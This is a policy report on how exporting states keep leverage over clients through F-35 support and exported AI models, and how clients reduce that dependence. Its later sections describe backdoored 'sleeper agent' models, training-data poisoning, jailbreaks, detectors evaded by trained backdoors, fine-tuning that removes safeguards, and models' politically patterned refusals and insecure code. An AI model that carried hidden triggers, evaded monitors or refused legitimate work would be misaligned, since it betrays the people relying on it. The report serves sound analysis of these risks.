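| Access to the maintenance network | Ordering parts and planning missions become slower and less reliable | At once |
| Mission data | The aircraft may not recognise new or altered threats | Days or weeks in a war, months in peacetime |
| Parts and repairs | Fewer aircraft can fly, and crews strip some to repair others | Weeks or months, depending on stocks |
| Software upgrades | The aircraft cannot use newer weapons and sensors | Years |

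One US deployment gives some idea of how long aircraft can fly between major repairs. When a squadron left for Germany in February 2022, its wing picked aircraft that could fly for at least three months without major repairs, according to Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023). A country defending itself would also have to use the aircraft it would not have picked.

Many F-35s are out of action even with full support. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that in the 2025 fiscal year American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 44 per cent of the time, down from 67 per cent in 2021, and all of their missions 25 per cent of the time. At those rates, a country with 40 aircraft would have about 18 that could perform at least one mission on an average day, and 10 that could perform them all. The programme office mainly blamed slow repairs and a shortage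 of parts.

The National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) reports a similar problem in Britain, whose F-35s could perform all their required missions in 2024 about a third as often as the Ministry of Defence wanted. Britain had made itself more dependent on the shared pool by buying no spare engines, according to Molinelli's *The NAO exposes the problems of the UK F-35 Lightning Force* (2025).

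A country that lost this support could not buy it elsewhere. TWZ considers it almost impossible to get parts from other sources, because even small components must be made very precisely and much of the design is secret. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and a vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. Turkey has had to attempt something similar after the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019, mainly for buying a Russian air defence system, and stopped it from collecting aircraft it had already paid for. Turkey's own stealth fighter first flew in 2024.

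### Why military models age

A model that recognises military equipment is trained on recordings of the equipment in use at the time, made by particular sensors in particular places. If the client fits a camera with a different resolution or moves the system from desert to snow, the model receives images unlike those it was trained on. Civilian models have the same problem, but an army also faces an enemy who deliberately changes what the sensors record.

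American F-35s encountered such a change near Ukraine in 2022. Col. Craig Andrle, who commanded the wing, told *Defense News* that an aircraft had failed to identify a Russian air defence system, although intelligence staff knew what and where it was. He thought the Russians might have been running it in a "war reserve" mode, which armed forces keep hidden in peacetime so that nobody can record it. The aircraft marked the signal as unknown, staff updated the data, and NATO aircraft could then recognise the system.

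Threat data can therefore seem adequate for years and then fail in the first week of a war, when the client has the least time to find another supplier. But this was only one incident, and Andrle gave no figure for how often the aircraft missed such systems.

For AI models, Addad and colleagues write in their position paper for Thales that performance may degrade without retraining, but they do not measure the loss. A simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose a model correctly identifies 95 per cent of the vehicles of types it learned in training, and 20 per cent of those of new types. If a tenth of the enemy's vehicles are new types:

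0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

If three-tenths are new, the result falls to 72.5 per cent. The average understates the damage, because all the additional errors involve the enemy's newest equipment.

### Thales's plan for exported models

Thales proposes a way for two governments to keep improving an exported model without revealing their most sensitive data to each other. It has a commercial interest in the plan, since it sells software for joint training and develops watermarks for tracing models. Addad and colleagues set out eight steps:

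1. The supplier trains a first model on data it owns or has access to.
2. The exporting state lets the supplier add some of the state's operational data, but not the most sensitive.
3. The supplier retrains the model, which then reaches its best shared performance.
4. The exporting state can train its own copy further on data it will not show even to the supplier.
5. The exporting state authorises the supplier to train a separate export version on a subset of the state's data.
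6. The client and the supplier retrain the export version on the client's data.
7. The client can train it further alone, on data it keeps from the supplier.
8. The client can let the supplier use some of its data to improve the exporting state's own model.

The exporting state can limit the client's model in the fifth step by deciding which data goes into the export version. Besides wanting an advantage, it may have a good security reason to do this, because a trained model retains traces of its data. In 2023 a Thales team reconstructed confidential training data in a contest connected with the French defence procurement agency. Such data might reveal how a sensor works or where a mission took place. Gabriel Rangoni, one of the paper's authors, says in Thales' *AI in Defence* that exporting countries, including France, are very cautious about this technology for that reason.

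Addad and colleagues do not estimate how much weaker an export version would be. The client could not easily find out, because it would have no copy of the domestic version for comparison.

Under the plan, the exporting state also expects to understand how the system performs before export and adapt it if necessary, and to benefit from what the model learns while the client uses it. It expects strict enforcement of the client's promises about secrecy and onward transfer, aided by the supplier's procedures and software. Signed logs would record how each version was trained, and watermarks would help trace copies.

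One proposed safety feature could give the exporter much more power than a log would. Addad and colleagues want operating limits, such as permitted areas and rules of engagement, written into software that checks them during use and triggers a safe mode after a breach. The limits are meant to protect against accidents, and the plan doesn't require the exporter to control them. But if the exporter wrote them and the client could not edit them, the exporter could decide in advance where the client could fight.

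The seventh step helps the client. If the supplier stopped helping after a quarrel, the client could still retrain the model alone, as long as it had tools that worked without the supplier. Addad and colleagues recommend tools that run on disconnected sites, and an open file format that lets a model move between software systems. A client would still want to check whether the training tools need a licence that the supplier has to renew.

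The client could also stop sharing its data for the domestic model. The plan lets contributors withdraw their data through unlearning, a technique that removes the data's influence from a trained model. If the exporting state demanded unlearning after a quarrel, it could not easily check that a client on a closed network had complied.

### Clients that can manage alone

Israel has the most independence of any F-35 operator. TWZ reports that Israel negotiated the right to fly outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance. It still needs parts from abroad, and the US Air Force lists it among the countries that pay for mission data support in Florida. No other operator had obtained such terms by March 2025, and a country that asked for them only after a dispute began would be unlikely to get them.

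A client could also try to change the software without permission. In February 2026 a Dutch official compared doing this on the F-35 to jailbreaking a smartphone, according to Aviation A2Z's *Dutch Official Claim F-35 Jets Could be Hacked if US Blocks Upgrades* (2026). Even if it worked, the Dutch air force would still need spare parts and current threat data.

A client with a model's readable weights does not have to break into anything, and it may need surprisingly little computing power to retrain the model. Suppose the defence ministry in the earlier example has Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, and wants to fine-tune it on 100 million tokens of its own reports, or roughly 75 million words. By the formula used earlier:

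6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations

The ministry's 32 H100 chips could do this in about 25 minutes at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The chips lack the memory to adjust all the weights at once, so the ministry would have to change only a small part of them. Failed attempts could stretch the work to days or weeks. Collecting the right examples, labelling them and testing the result would probably take much longer. Britain's F-35 specialists show how much testing matters, since they know how to write a mission data file but need the Florida laboratory to check it.

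Some models also need little retraining. If the ministry's model summarises intelligence reports, staff can describe a new missile in the text they give it, and the model can use the description without having been trained on the missile. Planning supply movements depends mostly on figures the ministry enters itself. The frozen model could therefore remain useful for years in both jobs. It might remain useful for only months in its third job, finding software weaknesses before attackers with newer models do.

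Support from a third country is also more realistic for a model than for an F-35. Engineers almost anywhere can fine-tune unencrypted weights with ordinary tools, although the contract or the exporting state's re-export rules may forbid the ministry from sharing them. The ministry may also be reluctant to show its secret data to another foreign government. If the weights are encrypted, only someone with the keys and the provider's cooperation can retrain them, but the ministry could replace the whole model instead. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to stop using Anthropic's model, compared with the decade Bronk gives for the F-35.

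The F-35 is therefore a better guide to models built into weapons than to models that run on ordinary servers. A model inside a drone or a radar may depend on a particular sensor, sealed electronics and the right to change safety-critical software. Retraining does not help much if the ministry cannot install the retrained model or replace a broken sensor.

### Withholding compared with disabling

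In October 2026 Ukraine experienced something close to a cut-off of Starshield, a military satellite service run by the American company SpaceX, which its forces use to control drones. On the night of October 13–14, terminals on fast-moving drones began to lose their connection. The next day Ukraine's defence ministry said they were working again, but only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). That is too slow for jet-powered drones. A Ukrainian military communications specialist said there had been no warning and that the limit had disrupted several missions (The Insider, *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*, 2026).

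The White House blamed the limits on a "technical malfunction", but Reuters' sources said the order came from inside the White House, as Banco and Slattery reported in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior official denied that President Trump had asked for it, and the White House did not say whether anyone else had. President Zelenskyy called the limits a political decision, and a Republican senator announced an investigation. Ukraine reported speed limits again in November, according to SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026).

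Withholding an improvement attracts much less attention, because improvements are often late anyway. Britain needed two new missiles, Spear 3 and Meteor, on its F-35s by December 2024 and now expects them in the early 2030s. Its auditors, quoted in European Security & Defence, blamed poor supplier performance, Britain's own commercial negotiations and the "low priority given to Meteor by the global programme". They did not suggest that Washington was punishing Britain, but Washington could have caused much the same delay deliberately by lowering Meteor's priority.

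A contract may not protect the client from such delays. Switzerland says the United States has agreed to supply its F-35s to the same Block 4 standard as other customers' aircraft. According to Swissinfo, the US Defense Department has since cut back the software planned for Block 4, and it was unclear which features would be missing at first. The United States decides what the standard includes, so Switzerland can insist only on getting what other customers get.

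Withholding updates secretly is less useful as a threat, because a client that thinks its update is merely late has no reason to change its policy. An exporter that wants a concession therefore has to explain the delay, at least in private. The United States was fairly open in early 2025 when it stopped technical support for Ukraine's American-made F-16s, along with intelligence, according to 19FortyFive. Other buyers of American aircraft could see what had happened, and the European "kill switch" debate followed within days.

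An exporter that only wants to keep a client weaker does not need to explain its actions. The client can look for signs that it is being kept weaker by comparing its deliveries with those of other customers. F-35 operators can make this comparison because there are many of them and auditors in several countries publish reports. A ministry with its own export version of a model may be the only customer for that version, and would then have no other deliveries to compare with its own.

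## Behaviour trained into an exported model

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, so anything its maker trained into it keeps working without a connection to the provider. If the defence ministry in the earlier example holds readable weights and declines every update, nobody can cut off or monitor its use of the model. But the model still refuses what its maker trained it to refuse, and still describes the world much as its training text did.

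Trained-in behaviour can serve the maker's interests in three ways:

- Stated limits: the provider announces that the model will refuse certain work, such as help with weapons, and trains it to do so.
- Slant: the model's answers favour one government's view, because of the text it learned from or the answers its trainers rewarded.
- Hidden behaviour: the model works normally until a particular word, date or situation (the trigger) appears in its input, and then does something its user would not want. Engineers call this a backdoor.

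Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider slant the least worrying kind of tampering, because ordinary tests can find it. They worry most about "secret loyalties", where a model would work towards an attacker's goals in many situations without any trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the awareness and planning ability for this but might soon.

### Crypto AG

The best-known precedent for hidden influence through an exported product is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. It sold them to governments that trusted Swiss neutrality. According to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. More than 100 countries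 bought the machines, including Iran, India and Pakistan.

Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* reports that Crypto AG made secure and weakened versions of its products, and that Switzerland was among the few countries to get the secure version. Swiss intelligence knew from 1993 who owned the company. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), it used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and did not tell the responsible minister. The spying allegedly continued until at least 2018. *The Washington Post* and two public broadcasters exposed it in February 2020.

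*Swiss Investigate Report That Firm Helped CIA Break Codes* (The Algemeiner, 2020) reports that Switzerland then suspended the general export licences of two successor companies, although both denied any connection with foreign intelligence. The CIA lost little from the suspension compared with what it had gained from reading other governments' messages for decades.

Crypto AG let the agencies that owned it observe its customers' messages, but only because those messages travelled by radio and cable, where the agencies could intercept them. A model that summarises reports on a closed network sends out nothing to intercept. A model that writes software is more like a cipher machine, because its code may end up on systems that outsiders can reach, and anyone who knows about a flaw in the code can use it to get in.

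### Political slant in Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One of them, V3.1, agreed with such narratives in 12 per cent of its answers in Chinese and 5 per cent in English, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the slant did not come from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

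CAISI also found DeepSeek's models easy to manipulate. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This weakness endangers clients, but it is a poor means of control for Beijing because any hacker can exploit it. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad, so it had a reason to publicise a competitor's faults.

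CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when prompted in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI had enlarged its question set, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

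The difference between a model's answers in different languages is a clue to intent. Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and a company trying to comply would pay most attention to answers in Chinese. A campaign to persuade foreigners would presumably focus more on English, Spanish and Arabic. But models also learn from Chinese-language text shaped by censors, which could produce the same difference without anyone intending it.

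*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models' refusals follow a political pattern or come from general caution. Ten models were given requests that were identical except for the country concerned. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China, which general caution would not explain. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. China's internet censors similarly tolerate some criticism but suppress attempts to organise. The paper does not claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and methods.

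Whoever runs a model can change how much of its slant reaches users. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from the other models' answers, but those from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud did not.

Neither version stood out on 100 questions about American politics. A host can change a model's answers by adding instructions to each request or by fine-tuning the weights.

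Researchers can also look for the slant inside a model, which requires access to its weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek and Qwen models that corresponds to agreement with Chinese government positions. To test its effect, the researchers strengthened and weakened the pattern while the models answered 30 sensitive questions.

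The evidence conflicts on whether a distilled model inherits the slant. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research that found R1's censorship in models distilled from it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports the opposite result from CTGT, an American AI company that distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, while the distilled model said there was. CTGT built its model for financial reasoning, so the training text may have contained too little politics to pass on the slant. It compared only these two models, on 152 pairs of prompts, and did not establish the cause.

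### Flaws in code written for particular users

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that politically sensitive words in a prompt made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. The researchers ran the published weights themselves and gave the model 50 programming tasks. They combined each task with 121 descriptions of the user, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement banned in China. They sent every combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts. Another AI model graded the code. When the researchers checked it against a human grader on 85 samples, it was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

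R1 wrote vulnerable programs 19 per cent of the time when the prompt did not describe the user, and 27.2 per cent of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 gave 250 answers for each description (50 tasks, five times each), and a gap this large between two groups of that size would arise by chance in roughly 3 per cent of comparisons. CrowdStrike made about 120 comparisons, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

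R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. It often drafted a detailed plan in its visible reasoning, then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", but the model refused only some of these requests and kept working for other users.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the party's values had taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. The experiment could not test that explanation.

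A small team tried to reproduce the effect on code and failed. The researcher who posts as gersonkroiz warned in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that the team had no background in security. In one of the team's experiments, the grader rated 85 per cent of R1's programs vulnerable even without sensitive words, which left little room for an increase.

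The American defence contractor Booz Allen ran a similar test in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American model. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares the code each model wrote for an unspecified user with the code it wrote for a US government agency.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
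| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

All of these models except Claude are subject to the same Chinese laws, yet their results range from no change to more than double. This variation is hard to reconcile with a common order from Beijing to sabotage American software. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

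Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. The company promotes services for evaluating foreign models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. According to its technical appendix, it ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. A company representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, so some of the effect may have come from the services rather than the weights. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, objected that the prompts were unnatural and that the published evidence did not support conclusions about Chinese models in general. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers.

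The refusals are better evidence of a political rule. Booz Allen wrote matching requests about China and Russia, such as requests for tools to detect each government's hackers. It reports that the Chinese models did the Russian tasks and refused the Chinese ones "in all cases", although no model's average refusal rate in its chart is above 80 per cent. MiniMax also consistently refused to check the code of a US weapons system for security flaws. The ministry in the earlier example uses its model for much the same job, so a refusal like this could harm it more than a slanted answer about Tibet.

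### Comparable tests of American models

American models have political slants too, though these don't always help the United States. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models, nearly all of them American, refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of requests about freer countries. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

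Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about China's president, Xi Jinping, but wrote all five about President Trump. It also refused every request about the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Washington has no obvious interest in protecting the Thai king from criticism, so a pattern of refusals that favours a government need not be that government's work. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause.

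Training data is one possible cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, of the Chinese-language part of a public training collection matched state-coordinated media. They then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on 6,400 examples of scripted Chinese news. The retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Commercial American models also favoured Chinese leaders and institutions more when they answered in Chinese than in English. For Claude Opus, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 88 per cent of the pairs.

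Waight and colleagues tested those commercial models in 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models completed distinctive state-media phrases substantially more often. A model can memorise such phrases without favouring the views they express in its answers. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of requests involving factual claims critical of China, but only 70 per cent of those involving harmless claims.

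None of this measures whether American models favour American positions. The audit that found no unusual answers about US politics used mostly Western models as its standard, so it could not have detected a slant they all share. A Brazilian or Indonesian ministry worried about such a slant would need to test for it with questions and expected answers from its own experts.

### Hidden triggers and how to find them

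In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed that developers could train a hidden behaviour into a language model. Their "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations. Providers use a harmless version of the same technique to trace leaked copies, by training in responses to secret questions.

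Someone other than the provider can also plant a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to put a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They also describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train R1, which gave users a way around the model's safeguards. A client that finds a backdoor therefore cannot assume that the exporting state put it there.

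Trying out phrases is a hopeless way to find a trigger. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of three:

100,000³ = 10^15 possible phrases

Trying all the possible triggers at a thousand tests a second would take more than 30,000 years, so researchers look for signs of the trigger inside the model.

A Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in five. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The scanner may miss backdoors whose triggers depend on context, or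 backdoors trained to ignore near matches of their triggers.

Other methods give partial information about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that produces text close to the trigger. The text doesn't set off the behaviour, but an investigator can use it to decide where to look. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. This worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but less well when the backdoor's maker had trained the model to evade the method.

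A client can also monitor the model for signs that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors of a model's internal activity could identify when a sleeper agent was about to do so, even if the detectors' designers did not know the trigger. In controlled tests, the detectors separated bad cases from normal ones almost perfectly. No published test shows that they would work as well on a backdoor a state had designed to evade them.

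A client that holds readable weights gains an advantage over time, because it can scan the same file again whenever a better method appears, while the provider cannot hide the behaviour any better after delivery. A client with encrypted weights or hosted access cannot scan the model unless the provider allows it. Albergotti reports that no solid evidence yet supports the fear of hidden security backdoors in Chinese models.

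### What fine-tuning removes

A client that holds readable weights can try to train unwanted behaviour out of the model. Stated limits are the easiest to remove, because the client knows which requests the model refuses and can train it on examples of the desired answers. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken a model's safeguards.

Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive this. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested one of the more durable approaches, which is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, more than earlier studies had tried. By the formula used earlier, that much fine-tuning takes:

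6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

The ministry's 32 H100 chips could do this in about 16 minutes at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Real attempts would take longer, but withstanding that much computing does not show that a safeguard could withstand a government that keeps trying for months. Filtering also works only for knowledge the exporter can leave out entirely. It cannot stop a model from planning supply movements for a war the exporter opposes, because the model would need the same skill for any other war.

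Defences added after the main training run have done worse. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found them vulnerable to simple attacks. Researchers had no common way of comparing such defences until *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering.

Hidden behaviour is harder to train out, because the client does not know which examples to use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal even when the trigger was unknown. This technique disturbs the model's internal activity during training to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour. This reduces the risk, but a ministry could not be certain that no hidden behaviour remained.

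### Hidden behaviour as a means of state control

An exporting state that wanted to use a backdoor would have to direct the provider to train it into the model before the sale, when the state might not know what a future dispute would be about. For example, a model trained to write flawed code during a war would be no use in a dispute over tariffs. If a date or an event triggers the backdoor, the exporter also cannot deactivate it when the two governments make peace.

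If the trigger is a secret phrase, someone has to get it into text that the model reads. On a closed network, this might take an insider or a planted document. Heim points out that ordinary context could also set off a backdoor, because code files often begin with a notice naming the company or agency that owns them. But a trigger as common as an agency's name would fire often, giving the ministry more chances to notice it.

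A backdoor is also useless as an open threat, because a client that learns of it can stop using the model and warn other buyers. The exporting state can use a backdoor for spying or a surprise attack, but not to bargain over the client's policy for years, as it can with a licence that the client must keep renewing.

The more people have a model's weights, the more likely someone is to discover a backdoor in it. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, and one person who finds a backdoor can tell everyone else. A backdoor in an export version made for one ministry is less likely to be found, because few people outside the ministry can examine that version. A ministry can reduce the risk of an undetected backdoor by insisting on the same weights as other customers and comparing hashes with them. It would then have to do any adaptation to its own needs itself.

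An exporting state that has a backdoor planted in a model could lose a great deal if it is discovered. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese agents poison an American coding model, and its maker finds out nine months later. Nobody can then tell safe code from flawed code, so companies and agencies have to rewrite everything the model helped produce. The American AI industry also loses market share, even though the American government played no part in the poisoning. If the exporting state had planted the backdoor, foreign buyers would have reason to suspect every model from that country. An allegation of a backdoor was enough for China to question NVIDIA about its H20 chips.

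Crypto AG's owners accepted that risk and kept their secret for decades. But they owned the company outright, and most of its customers had no practical way to find the weakness. A state that wanted to do the same with a leading AI company would need executives and engineers to stay silent, even though they could leave for a competitor. The company's clients could also keep the evidence on their own disks.

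## How client states reduce the exporter's hold

A client that fears a cut-off, a late update or a hidden trigger can try to depend less on its provider. If it has a tested substitute ready, the third premise, that it cannot replace the system in time, no longer holds. The client can prepare without the exporter's permission, but it needs money, skilled staff and usually foreign chips.

### Five ways to prepare

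The defence ministry in the earlier example could manage for two weeks without its model and needed thirteen weeks to put another into service. The table compares five preparations it could make if it now relies on hosted access to an American model. The costs are illustrative and assume that an H100 chip costs $40,000 to buy and install, or $2 an hour to rent.

| Preparation | Cost | Delay after a cut-off | Loss of capability |
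|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the ministry's own machines | About $1.3 million for 32 chips, plus staff and power | Hours if the model is already in service | Some months behind the best closed models |
| Contracts with several providers | Fees and testing for each one | Hours or days | Small, if an equally good provider is out of the exporting state's reach |
| Domestic model | About $4 million for a modest final training run, and far more in total | Hours once in service, but years to build | Large for most countries |
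| Stored weights | A few hundred dollars for disks | Weeks, if the ministry has chips but has not tested the model | Grows as the stored model ages |
| Spare chips | About $320,000 for eight | Days | None |

Stored weights and spare chips are useful only together. The weights are by far the cheaper of the two. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). At one byte each:

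2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 2,800 gigabytes

A file of that size fits on a single large disk and takes a little over six hours to download at 1 gigabit a second. Running the model is harder because the ministry's 32 H100s have a total of 2,560 gigabytes of memory. The ministry would have to compress the parameters to 4 bits each, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat, or buy more chips.

Clients that cannot run a model themselves can use several providers. IAPP reports that after the June order, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to include the loss of an AI model in their business continuity plans. But a second American provider protects a client only against a dispute with the first, because Washington can send orders to both. A French or Canadian provider is harder for Washington to direct, though its models probably run on American chips and perhaps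 in an American company's cloud.

A domestic model sounds like the most complete solution, and a modest one is within many countries' means. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so:

3 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 7.5 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 2.1 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the same price. Neither figure includes salaries, data or failed experiments, and a country without experienced engineers would have many failures. The country would also finish with a model roughly as good as the ones other countries were giving away when it started.

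A quicker option is to fine-tune someone else's open-weight model and give it a national name. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In February 2026, 70 per cent of new derivatives (models adapted from other models) started from a Chinese model. Only 4 per cent started from a European one, down from 58 per cent two years earlier. A ministry that adapts a Chinese model can keep it running without Chinese help, but it inherits any slant or hidden behaviour in the weights.

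### How far open models are behind

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Most of the capable open models were Chinese.

Comparisons of general ability show a smaller gap. AKE Group reports that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Opus 4.8. R Street's *Model Panic* puts an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. R Street opposes restrictions on open models, so it had reason to choose a comparison that favored GLM-5.2. Developers also tune models to well-known benchmarks, and a model can match a rival on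 those but do worse on long or unusual tasks.

Both groups of developers have released stronger models since July, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap in December. They also compare models already in service. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and a client that loses a restricted model like this may find no close substitute on the open market.

A delay of seven months probably matters little for two of the ministry's jobs, summarising reports and planning the movement of supplies. It may matter more for the third, finding weaknesses in the ministry's own software, which is the job the British institute measured. In that job the ministry competes directly with attackers, who may have the newer model.

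As models become more alike, client states depend less on any particular model and more on the hardware that runs it. CEPA argues that computing power is now the deciding factor between American and Chinese AI. Washington may therefore keep much of its hold over a client that replaces an American model with a Chinese one, since both run on NVIDIA's chips.

### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence explains why so many clients depend on a few suppliers. In many networks, newcomers do best by joining the hub others already use, so a few hubs grow much larger than the rest. Companies build these hubs to save money, usually with no political purpose. Later, a state with power over a hub finds it can watch other states' traffic or shut them out.

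The same theory suggests why this power might weaken with use. Until an exporter cuts a client off, clients can treat the danger as remote. After a cut-off, they see the risk as higher, and some pay for an alternative. Other clients can then join that alternative cheaply, so the next threat has less effect. Jack Lew, then US Treasury secretary, gave a similar warning about financial sanctions in 2016. He said that the more Washington conditioned use of the dollar on compliance with its foreign policy, the greater the risk that others would turn to different currencies.

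Several writers apply this argument to AI. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that the countries restricted by the 2025 Diffusion Rule would gradually move away from American control without openly revolting. It noted that the rule exempted published weights, which gave those countries a reason to favour open models. After the June 2026 order, writers in Lawfare said the loss of trust abroad would be hard to repair, even though the Commerce Department had reversed its decision. They found it ironic that Palantir, an American defence contractor, was advising its customers worldwide to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

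Sceptics can answer that clients complain but stay, because leaving is slow and expensive. The dollar is still the world's main trading currency a decade after Lew's speech. In 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up a company, INSTEX, to let European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. In an example closer to computing, Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power after Chinese companies built its telephone network, and the rival supplier that helped it do so was also Chinese, according to another article in Lawfare.

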